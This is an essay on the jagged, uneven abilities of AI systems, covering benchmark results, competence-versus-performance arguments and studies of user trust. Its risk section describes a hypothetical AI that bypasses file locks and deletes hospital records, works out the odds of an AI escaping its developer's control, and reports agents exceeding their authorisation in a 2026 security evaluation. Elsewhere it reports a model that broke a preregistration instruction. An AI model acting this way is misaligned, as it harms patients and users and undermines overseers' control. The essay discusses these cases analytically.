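People who fail easy tasks are often still thought to have understanding. When H.J.A. couldn't recognise a drawing of a carrot, nobody concluded that he didn't know what a carrot was. His case is open to the objection that recognising a carrot by sight is a different task from knowing what it is. The objection doesn't apply to the young coconut seller in Recife, who multiplied 35 by 4 correctly at his stall and wrongly on paper.

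We still credit the boy with understanding what four coconuts cost, because we know how he got the right answer and which step went wrong on paper. It would be much harder to say what he understood if we had seen only his two answers, one right and one wrong, and with AI systems we usually see only the answers.

Sometimes there may be no clear answer. Christopher passed one kind of false-belief test and failed another, so it seems arbitrary to say either that he understands false beliefs or that he doesn't.

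The first premise is more plausible as a statement about probabilities. Suppose an examiner is 90 percent sure that a student understands a topic. Students who understand it get an easy question wrong 5 percent of the time, and students who don't understand it get the question wrong 60 percent of the time. One wrong answer lowers the odds that the student understands the topic from 9:1 to 9:12, so the examiner should now be about 43 percent sure. A second, independent wrong answer lowers this to about 6 percent.

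For AI systems, nobody knows what number should replace the 5 percent. If a system that understands a topic still fails 30 percent of easy questions for unrelated reasons, a single failure should lower the examiner's confidence only from 90 to 82 percent. Failing one question ten times is also much weaker evidence than failing ten different questions, because a model that keeps getting the car-wash question wrong is probably repeating the same mistake.

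### Failing for unrelated reasons

That number depends on how often a system performs below its competence. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone argued that people and machines can behave differently because they face different constraints, even when their underlying abilities are alike. An earlier experiment he ran with Zhenglong Zhou shows how this can happen. Image-recognition programs seem to see nothing like people do when they confidently identify meaningless-looking patterns as familiar objects. But a program has to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a person can say that the picture looks like noise. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose among labels too, the people picked the program's label much more often than chance would predict.

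Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers readily doubt that a model's success shows competence, but rarely doubt that its failure shows a lack of competence. They call this an anthropocentric bias, meaning that researchers judge models by human standards without good reason. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related double standard, in which researchers expect almost perfect grammar from a model before crediting it with human-like competence, but overlook people's mistakes.

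Several kinds of changes can reveal hidden competence:

- **Asking more directly.** One can ask a model which of two sentences is better English, or check whether it gives "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied". Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that the second method often gives better results. The first also requires the model to make explicit judgements about grammar, which is a separate skill.
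- **Giving models the same preparation as people.** In one comparison, people did better than models on sentences with deeply nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received nothing. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, models did as well as people or better.
- **Allowing more computation.** One experimental model can repeat its internal calculations before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks".

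A fourth kind of obstacle is harder to remove by changing the prompt. A network can learn a general method for a type of arithmetic while its memorised answers still interfere. Researchers have to look inside the network to detect this.

*PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about systems that change step by step, shows that extra computation doesn't always help. It reports each model's score at settings marked M, H and XH, presumably medium, high and extra-high reasoning effort.

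| Model | Easy items, M | Easy items, H | Hard items, M | Hard items, H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.5 | 96.5 | 51.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.0 | 94.5 | 42.5 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 93.0 | 90.0 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.5 | 61.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Guessing would probably give a score of 50, since weak models score about that at every level of difficulty. At the medium effort setting, Gemini failed many easy items that it could solve with more effort, so those failures were not good evidence that it lacked the ability. Luna's score on the hard items stayed at 50.0 even at the highest setting, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain its failures, although some other obstacle could.

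### When the excuse stops being testable

Someone determined to defend a model can always suggest another obstacle to explain its failures. Millière and Rathkopf partly guard against this by requiring that an obstacle actually lower performance and be conceptually separate from the ability in question.

People can disagree about the second requirement. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models did at least as well as people on letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (The answer is MNQ.) Martha Lewis and Mitchell then put the alphabet in a different order, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a program to help them. Millière and Rathkopf mostly side with Webb, although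 they note that people also have to keep track of how many letters to move.

Webb's excuse is testable because it predicts that models will solve the new puzzles if they can use a program to count. If they still failed, the excuse would be wrong. It would become untestable if its defenders then blamed the prompt, and then some unidentified interference, without ever saying what result would change their minds.

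Improvement with help is also weak evidence of an ability if the help gives away the answer. When Li and colleagues told models that the car had to be at the car wash, the models improved, but the question was meant to test whether they would notice this themselves. A hint to check for unstated requirements would be fairer. Researchers should also try the same help on a system known to lack the ability. If that system improves just as much, the help itself explains the improvement.

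The phrase "ideal conditions" needs limits for the same reason. With unlimited time, tools and hints, almost any system could be competent at almost anything. A practical limit is to allow only the help the system would have in actual use, or the help a person would have in the same test.

*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) suggests a definition that is easier to test: performance at a language task is competent when it depends on the properties of words that matter for the task and on no others. Applied to the car wash, this means the need to bring the car should settle the answer and the distance should have no effect. In the models that Li and colleagues studied, both had an effect. The models had partly grasped the requirement but did not give it enough weight, so neither "understands" nor "doesn't understand" describes them accurately. By this definition, the doctors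 swayed by the wording of cancer statistics also fell short of full competence.

### When a success has another source

Even if a model clearly fails to understand something, we need evidence about where its successes come from. A famous warning is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse failed when it couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. It had been reacting to tiny movements that people made when it reached the right number.

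Besides finding questions that the horse got wrong, Pfungst identified the shortcut behind its success and showed that the success disappeared without it. The rulers in the photographs of skin lesions are a similar case. A wrong answer about kiwis can make us suspect a shortcut, but it doesn't identify one.

A model's success can be real even if its method is unfamiliar. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that adds numbers by a general method different from the one people use. They argue that this model can add, but that a model that looks up memorised sums cannot, because it has no way to work out new ones. They call the assumption that only human methods count "mechanistic chauvinism".

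### From one subject to all subjects

Defenders of AI often point out that people can also have one ability and lack another. If a professor can subtract but can't tell from a sentence who killed the lion, then a model's silly mistake about a car wash is weak evidence about its mathematical ability. By the same reasoning, success at advanced mathematics is weak evidence about whether a system can plan a trip to the car wash. Anyone who excuses the failures this way can't also treat the successes as proof of general understanding.

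Mitchell writes that one skill doesn't predict similar skills in AI. If that were entirely true, a model's failure on a word problem would be no evidence about its grasp of anything else, and critics would find it hard to draw conclusions from such failures about its understanding of the world. The strong correlations between benchmarks suggest that some inference from one ability to another is justified, for failures as well as successes, but they are a poor guide to individual weaknesses.

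Most of the evidence concerns particular subjects or concepts. Mancoridis and colleagues tested 32 concepts one at a time and found that seven older models could define many of them but not reliably apply them. The car-wash results show that models that noticed most unstated requirements had a weakness with one type. Neither result shows that the models understood nothing in these areas or that they lacked understanding elsewhere.

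If general understanding means having no such gaps, people don't have it either. If it means being able to apply what one has learned to new subjects, Sutskever's claim is the relevant one, and isolated silly mistakes can't show whether it is true. Researchers could test it directly by teaching people and models several invented concepts, with the same explanations and the same few examples, then asking both to apply the concepts in new settings. Because the concepts would be invented, models couldn't rely on answers they had seen in training. The mistakes would also show whether models misunderstand new ideas in ways that people don't. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that they do, but their experiments couldn't establish this because they had no human group.

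## Whether the failures disappear in newer systems

People who defend AI systems often respond to a silly mistake by predicting that the next model won't make it. This can mean that developers fix particular failures, so that one model misreads clocks and its successor reads them correctly. It can also mean that a model's abilities become more even, as the worst catch up with the best, or that nobody can find an easy task that the newest models fail. These changes don't have to happen together. Developers could fix a thousand failures without making the models' abilities any more even, if their strengths improved just as fast.

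Testing any of these predictions takes repeated measurements, in which older and newer models take the same test.

### Reading a clock

Most people learn to read a clock as children, but in September 2025 no leading AI model could do it reliably. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) describes ClockBench, a test that Alek Safar built from 180 clock faces. Five people read 89.1 percent of them correctly, with a median error of three minutes. The best of eleven models read 13.3 percent correctly, with a median error of an hour.

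Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reported that the top model read 50.1 percent of clocks correctly, and contrasted this with a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By September 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 66.7 percent, compared with 90.7 percent for people. Safar keeps the full set of clocks private, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. They have become better at reading clocks, but a model that misreads one in three is still too unreliable to be much use for telling the time.

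Clock reading did not always improve along with other abilities. On an intermediate leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL that answers directly scored 39.4 percent, while the version that reasons at length first scored 14.4 percent. GPT-5 scored 32.8 percent in its chat version and 11.1 percent at its high reasoning setting.

Other visual weaknesses have shrunk too. Epoch AI photographed IKEA furniture that its staff had assembled incorrectly and asked models to find the mistake using the manual. IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺”* (2026) reports that the leading model of November 2025 found the mistake in 28 percent of the photographs, and that GPT-6 Astra found it in 80 percent ten months later. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs of its rooms, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now ties with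 the human score.

### Nine abilities in six models

Finding out whether a system's whole profile of abilities is becoming more even requires testing more than one skill. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave nine tests to six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. One test uses balanced scales: if three yellow triangles balance three purple crosses, what balances one yellow triangle? Harder questions link several scales. A companion test presents the same kind of problem in pictures. In another test, the model has to identify the essential part that the researchers removed from an image.

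The models got these percentages right:

| | Flash 1.5 | Pro 1.5 | Flash 2.5 | Pro 2.5 | Flash 3.0 | Pro 3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary | 96 | 97 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Four memory tests, average | 54 | 69 | 82 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Algebra in words | 46 | 62 | 87 | 90 | 95 | 97 |
| Algebra in pictures | 31 | 28 | 69 | 69 | 92 | 97 |
| Completing a pattern | 29 | 36 | 53 | 62 | 84 | 80 |
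| Spotting what is missing | 53 | 55 | 53 | 63 | 69 | 80 |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that the models improved far faster at algebra in words than at algebra in pictures, and that their ability to make sense of a scene stayed "largely stagnant". This fits the first four models but not the last two. Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well at algebra in words and in pictures, and spotted 80 percent of the missing parts. The missing-parts test has only 49 images, so the model's true rate could be from about 65 to 90 percent. The researchers found a similar pattern in the visual tests for OpenAI's models, up to GPT-5.4.

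The gap between a model's best and worst test scores has fallen from 67 percentage points to 20, so abilities have become much more even by this measure. But no score can exceed 100, so once a model's best scores reach that limit, further improvement can only shrink the gap. Counting mistakes gives a different impression. Gemini 1.5 Flash was about equally bad at two tests: it got 21 of 39 algebra word problems wrong and failed to spot the missing part in 23 of 49 pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 1 algebra problem wrong and failed to spot 10 missing parts. Algebra results are therefore a worse guide to the newer model's ability with pictures than to the older model's, even though the newer model is better at both.

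### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The steepest gains are on the ARC-AGI tests, which the ARC Prize Foundation designs to be easy for people and hard for AI. The first two versions are puzzles with coloured grids. The best score on version 2 was 3.0 percent in May 2025. Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4 percent in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and GPT-6 Astra reached 95.0 percent in September, according to OpenAI's own table.

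Version 3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover by trial and error what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games and that every leading model scored below 1 percent. Six months later the picture had changed completely:

| Model | Standard set-up | OpenAI's preferred settings |
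| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at launch, in revised figures) | 0.50% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The scoring makes the rise look steeper than it was. For each level, a model's score is

(human actions / model actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. A model that solves a level with ten times as many actions as the human standard gets 1 percent for it, and halving the number of actions quadruples the score. Near-zero scores therefore do not mean that the early models could do nothing. The human standard is also demanding, since it comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A person who needed twice as many moves would score 25 percent.

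The last column shows how much the scores depend on memory. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent when the software discarded its reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the score rose to 38.3 percent when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar contrast for Astra, between a standard set-up that keeps only the notes the model saves and one that also preserves its reasoning between steps. A person who forgot everything but their own notes after each move would play worse too, so some of what looked like missing ability was poor performance under hard conditions.

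In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that Astra's successor was the first model to score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. As the title indicates, users still complained about the model's failures.

### Why new tests always find something

New weaknesses keep appearing as old ones disappear. In October 2026 the start-up Elorian and the company Scale AI published Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of what people grasp about a scene without thinking. One question shows a long shelf of law books and asks whether two more white ones would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered no all three times. Across 522 questions, people scored 93.1 percent and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6 percent,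 according to the Russian site iXBT's *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026).

Some of the questions are less clear-cut. One asks which side of a painting a traveller entered from. The three models answered the lower left, but the test counts only the bottom edge as correct. Still, a gap of nearly 40 points is too large for such questions to explain.

Physical tasks provide another example. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test in which nine models controlled a simulated robot. All nine steered it perfectly around packages in a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. This pattern is close to what Moravec observed in 1988. It may not last long either, since GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 71.0 points across the ten tasks, up from 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra, which was released less than three months earlier.

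A sceptic about such results could object that test builders look for questions that current models fail, so a new test will show low scores however good the models have become. Suppose a builder wants 100 easy questions that a model gets wrong. The builder has to try about 500 questions if the model fails one easy question in five, and about 5,000 if it fails one in fifty. The model scores zero on the finished test in both cases, although it fails a tenth as often in the second. The number of questions the builder had to try would be more informative than the score.

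This objection applies especially to the ARC-AGI series, because ARC Prize says it aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and that its tests must advance as AI does. The best score on version 2 rose from 3 to 95 percent in 16 months. On version 3 it rose from under 1 percent to 62.7 percent in six months, or to nearly 100 percent with more favourable settings. Someone who compared only the first scores on the two versions would miss this progress.

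Using the same method, a researcher could follow a competent adult for a year, record only their mistakes, and compile an exam on which that adult had scored zero. The adult would probably get most of it right on a second try, however, whereas the three models got the bookshelf question wrong every time.

Selection therefore undermines any claim about how common failures on easy tasks are, but these failures still exist. People also find them without setting out to build a test. The screenwriter John August describes in *Frontier models are surprisingly bad at jigsaw puzzles* (2026) how he came across one by accident and spent hours exploring it.

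### Patching one failure at a time

The opposite objection is that developers fix failures only when they become famous. Kaj Sotala made this argument in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*. His examples included a sliding puzzle, noughts and crosses, and an instruction to ask only one question at a time. He said that companies might fix these failures after reading about them, and that he would not change his mind at all if later models succeeded at all of his tasks.

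That position is reasonable for the exact tasks he published. Asking the newest models whether to walk or drive to the car wash would likewise tell us little, because the question has appeared in so many articles that a correct answer might come from one of them. A useful retest would need a new errand with the same hidden requirement.

The ARC-AGI results offer some evidence of narrow fixes. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game with software that people had written specially for it, and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. Opus 5's result is harder to interpret. ARC Prize credits its large improvement to stronger logical reasoning, but Anthropic developed the model after the format of the games had become public. The Decoder compares the result with Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved far less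 over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

The furniture results suggest that models can also improve without training for a particular test. Epoch AI published the results in September 2026, and if the photographs were new, nobody could have trained the earlier models for that test, yet scores rose steadily with newer models. Clock reading is an intermediate case. Illingworth argues that the gap closed because somebody turned it into a benchmark. That may be right, but models that can read clocks they have never seen have learned a skill, not just a set of answers. Reading new clocks doesn't show that they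 can also read a pressure gauge.

A test that met both objections would draw easy tasks at random from ordinary life, keep them secret, and give them to each new generation of models and to a group of people. Random sampling would make the share of failures an estimate of how often models and people fail at such tasks, and secrecy would prevent developers from patching the failures individually.

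### What causes the gaps

Which failures will disappear depends on what causes them. One explanation, from Karpathy, is that training works best on tasks where a program can check the answer. Reading a clock face is such a task, because developers can generate any number of clocks and know the right time for each. Failures on tasks like this should disappear once a developer decides to work on them.

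In *Infinite midwit*, the blogger behind Experimental History draws a gloomier conclusion from the same idea. Developers can train and test skills with verifiable answers, but not those needed for questions such as how to live a good life, and he thinks AI lacks the latter as much as it did in 2022. His claim is hard to assess because if nobody can score these skills, nobody can measure whether they have improved. His judgement also rests mostly on his dislike of how models write.

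Another explanation is gaps in the training data. Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* notes that most pictures of watches show ten past ten, because sellers find that time attractive. The training pictures may also include too few clocks, and clock faces are hard to describe in words. More varied pictures should help with all three problems.

Architecture, the basic design of the network, would be the hardest cause to remove. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect it causes the visual failures, though they also mention poor training pictures as a possible cause. Scale AI's researchers draw a similar conclusion from Humanity's Sixth Sense, where they attribute 94 percent of errors to perception and only 5 percent to logic, and where longer reasoning did not help. But this shows only that the models perceive images poorly, which could result from either their design or their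 training data. The gap between algebra in words and algebra in pictures has closed, which suggests that at least some visual weaknesses did not come from the design, unless Google changed it along the way.

Clock reading is an example of how hard it is to separate these causes. According to *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip touches the numbers, but their accuracy drops sharply when the tip stops short of them. This makes the shorter hour hand harder to read than the minute hand. The same weakness should affect how models read compasses and speedometers. It could come from how networks process images or from a lack of suitable training examples, and the only way to find out is to train a model on more short pointers.

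Some failures occur because the system lacks a tool. A user asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time his run and stopped it after a few seconds, but it gave his time as 10 minutes and 12 seconds. According to R&D World, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that the voice model could not start a timer and guessed that a fix might take another year. Adding a timer would solve the problem without improving the model's abilities, although a better model would have responded that it had no timer.

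### A network that cannot solve the easiest puzzle

Researchers rarely know everything that went into a commercial model, so they can seldom trace a failure to its source. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small language model from scratch on only the 15-puzzle. The puzzle has 15 numbered tiles in a four-by-four frame with one empty square, and the player slides tiles into the gap until they are in order.

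Bhatia first invented a language for the puzzle, with 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop. A "sentence" begins with 16 symbols that describe the starting board, then lists the number of each tile moved, and ends with a full stop when the tiles are in order. He generated a million random boards, had a conventional program solve them, and trained the model to predict the next symbol in the resulting sentences. To play, the model receives a board and predicts the moves one symbol at a time.

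He then tested it on 3,000 new boards. In 2,996 cases it played exactly the moves the program would have played, and in two more it found another solution. It could not have memorised the solutions, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements and it had seen only about one in ten million of them.

Then he gave it a board one move from being solved. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. On an already solved board, it should have produced a full stop at once, but it again kept playing and lost. It had given its first wrong moves a probability of over 97 percent.

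The cause is that Bhatia trained the model on random boards, which are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards will probably include none. The model is almost perfect on hard boards, which were common in training, and gets much worse as the boards become easier. Bhatia points out that this is the opposite of how people learn.

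Each of the million solutions also ended with a board one move from completion. The model had therefore made the last move a million times, but only after a long series of moves, and almost certainly never from a starting board. It had evidently not learned to treat the same position the same way wherever it appeared. A person who had just solved a scrambled puzzle would immediately recognise a nearly solved one, so this is one of the clearest examples of a failure that a human expert would not share.

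Bhatia's experiment proves that a gap in the data is enough to produce an inhuman profile. The same network solved the hard boards, so its design was not the obstacle, and every answer was easy to check. Adding some nearly solved boards to the training data would presumably fix the failures. But the experiment does not prove that gaps in data cause the failures of commercial models, which learn from far more varied material. It only suggests that they might. People seldom have reason to write down what everybody knows, such as that you need to take the car to the car wash, so these facts may be rare in writing, much as easy boards are rare among random ones.

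### From simple errors to taste

Ethan Mollick has been describing the unevenness of AI since the 2023 experiment with consultants. His assessments give a rough record of how it has changed for one demanding user. In April 2025, in the passage that Willison reprinted, he called the best models "Jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He thought they were superhuman in many areas but so unreliable that it often took a human expert to work out where to trust them. That December, he argued in *The Shape of AI* (Mollick, 2025) that a single weak ability can hold up a whole job, so fixing it may suddenly make many other things possible. By September 2026, he saw "a kind of judgement and creativity" in the newest models, along with plenty of flaws, as he wrote in *The Overhang* on One Useful Thing.

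In November Mollick tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. He concludes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", meaning invented facts, and is therefore harder to describe. He asked the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in the result, but the first version was a joyless website with tests, and the second was a childish bell-ringing game. The model also confidently interpreted poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It corrected each problem within minutes of being told, but noticed none of them itself. A research paper it wrote ran to 182 pages because it answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

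Many teachers will know a student who does this. If these are the remaining gaps, AI systems are starting to fail in ways that are much easier to imagine in a person, which counts against a difference in kind. Mollick isn't sure how much of the Auden problem came from the model's weakness and how much came from a difference in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted.

However, one of his examples doesn't fit his conclusion. He had told the model to preregister its study, which means publicly recording the plan before looking at the results. The model kept the plans within the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. This was a failure to follow a plain instruction and had little to do with taste.

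Mollick's tests were also mostly long projects involving text and code. Leading models still miscounted mugs in a picture in Kelly and colleagues' exam, published two weeks later. Simple errors may have become rare in the work Mollick does while remaining common in tasks that depend on looking closely. In the same post, he wonders how long this phase will last, a line that Downes (2026) highlights in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*.

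### Lifelong deficits and short-lived models

Human deficits can last much longer. Jane Riddoch, Glyn Humphreys and colleagues retested H.J.A. for *Memories are made of this* (1999), some 16 years after his stroke, and found that he still had great difficulty recognising objects by sight. An AI weakness as conspicuous as his is unlikely to last 16 years. One could take this as a difference in kind, since a person's mix of strengths and weaknesses belongs to that person, whereas an AI system's seems to be temporary.

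But the comparison treats a series of models as if it were one individual. GPT-5 never learned to read clocks as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, a separate model that OpenAI trained later. A released model keeps its weaknesses unless its developer retrains it, and in that respect it changes less than H.J.A. could have. A series of models is more like a growing child. Children also go from being unable to read a clock to reading one easily within a year or two.

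AI systems and people still differ in how their weaknesses get fixed. When a developer fixes a weakness, every user of the new model benefits at once, whereas each child has to learn to tell the time separately. A new model can also do worse than its predecessor, as Opus 5 did on one of Ning's games, while a healthy child who has learned to read clocks rarely loses the ability.

The speed of change matters most for prediction. If a colleague has no sense of direction, one can safely assume that she will still have none next year. But someone who learned in September 2025 that the best models misread seven clocks out of eight, and relied on it a year later, would have been badly wrong. Users could avoid that mistake by testing each new version, and their findings would hold until the developer changed the model. Knowledge of an AI system's abilities therefore goes out of date sooner than knowledge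 of a person's. This would be a difference of degree even if the system's pattern of abilities turned out to be unlike any human being's.

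## When an AI failure should cause alarm

Even a weakness that developers will fix within a year can do harm in the meantime. The amount of harm depends partly on what else the system can do, and Morris and colleagues give two arguments about this that lead to opposite conclusions.

### The golem and the specialist

In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay giant that follows orders to the letter. Richard McElreath's *Statistical Rethinking* compares golems to statistical models, which are powerful but have no wisdom. Morris and colleagues use the term for an AI system that is superhuman at coding or science but lacks the common sense to work safely. Such a system might pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences.

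They also argue, more reassuringly, that a system with large gaps in its abilities cannot carry out a complex plan without people to fill the gaps. People would have more chances to notice the plan and stop it, so the risk of losing control of the system may be lower than for one with more even abilities.

Morris and colleagues offer no data for either argument and call for research. The arguments differ in what they assume about the system's weaknesses. In the golem argument, the system is strong at whatever does the damage and weak at judging whether to do it. In the specialist argument, it is weak at something the plan cannot do without, and the people who help it would recognise a harmful plan and refuse. These two invented profiles, in z-scores, show the difference:

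| | Golem | Specialist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | +3 | +3 |
| Getting past computer security | +3 | +3 |
| Planning | +1 | −2 |
| Foreseeing side effects | −2 | +1 |

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to free up storage space. It finds the largest old files, bypasses the lock on them and deletes them, destroying the only record of some patients' allergies. It was able to carry out every step, but it did not understand why somebody had locked the files.

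Suppose the specialist could escape its developer's control only by completing ten steps in a row. It succeeds at each of the first nine 99 percent of the time. The tenth step is to work out a plan for staying hidden for months, and it succeeds at that 5 percent of the time. Its chance of completing all ten is 0.99⁹ × 0.05, or about 4.6 percent. If a person did the planning and succeeded 90 percent of the time, the chance would be about 82 percent. The specialist argument is therefore not reassuring if someone, such as a criminal, wants to help the system escape.

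The two profiles contain the same four scores, so they have the same jaggedness index. The index cannot show which risk a system poses, because that depends on where the weaknesses are.

In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) uses the same multiplication to explain why one weak step can block a whole sequence of tasks. He expects people to design new sequences that avoid AI's weak steps, and someone with a harmful plan could do the same. The weak step may also improve. If the specialist learned to plan as well as the person, its chance of completing the whole sequence would rise 18-fold, whereas raising its other nine success rates to 99.9 percent would barely change that chance. For this kind of risk, it can therefore be more alarming when an AI stops failing in a familiar way than when it fails. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest tracking the level of a model's weakest ability, because complex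 attacks require several abilities at once.

Some alarming episodes fit neither profile. In 2026, highly capable agents broke into another organisation's systems during a security evaluation, going well beyond what their developer had authorised. The problem was mainly what the agents pursued and how well their developer contained them. The episode would be an example of uneven ability only if the agents had been unable to understand the limits.

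### Judging a system as if it were a person

People who assume that tasks are easier or harder for a model in the same order as for humans can misjudge it in two ways. After seeing it pass a difficult exam, they may trust it with an easy task that it will get wrong. They may also conclude that it is too stupid to be dangerous after seeing it recommend walking to the car wash to get a car washed.

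The second mistake may be more serious, because some harmful tasks require only one success. An attacker whose model breaks into a system in 3 percent of attempts has a 95 percent chance of getting in at least once in 100 independent attempts. Coey therefore argues that judging very uneven systems by their worst performance is close to the opposite of caution. By the time a model's worst ability matches that of people, its best abilities will far exceed theirs.

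In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these responses, using questions from 79 sets ranging from arithmetic to moral philosophy.

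For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. When they did, the changes followed regular patterns. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would lead to a change. It scored 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It predicted revisions more often after a wrong answer (46 percent) than after a right one (32 percent). In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to affect people's confidence about a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to, which would be a sensible way to judge a student.

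It worked less well for language models. People who saw Llama 2 correctly track three footballers as they swapped positions became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, which it got wrong. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their answers matched people's expectations, as estimated by BERT. GPT-4 scored highest when right and wrong answers counted equally, but lowest when the scoring assumed a very cautious user, who would rely on a model only when at least 99 percent sure it would be right.

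The researchers conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences. But the eight models' scores for the cautious user ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. Those scores also depend almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and do not reflect that a better model gets fewer wrong. The evidence is stronger that people were overconfident about all the models. The scores imply that people were, on average, slightly over 60 percent confident in a model on questions it would get wrong.

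A thought experiment in the same paper shows how a more capable model could give its user more wrong answers. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who gives the first model only arithmetic gets no wrong answers. If the user assumes the second model can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

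### What people do after a strange mistake

People can lose out by trusting a model too much or too little. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) used school mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard, although this difficulty affected their expectations only half as much as when they judged other people.

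In another experiment, participants repeatedly chose whether a person or an AI system should attempt a problem, and saw whether their choice succeeded. The success rates were:

| | Problems people find easy | Problems people find hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 78% | 23% |
| AI | 66% | 66% |

The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to AI. After 60 rounds, 55 percent of participants chose this policy when the AI system had a name and appeared to type its answers. When the researchers presented it as a neutral black box, 73 percent did, and the share who gave everything to AI fell from 34 to 15 percent. A human-like appearance therefore seems to encourage people to judge AI as they would a person.

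Dreyfuss and Raux also showed parents useless answers from a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some answers misunderstood the question in a way that a person might, and others in a way that no reasonable person would. Among parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39 percent chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49 percent of the other parents. Yet according to Colloquy, a podcast that covered the research, 95 percent of the chatbot's answers were helpful.

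Later evidence is mixed. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with mistakes in either the simplest or most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. They bid an average of 27 cents after one mistake and 21 cents after five. But they bid 23 cents after mistakes on simple diagrams and 25 cents after mistakes on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

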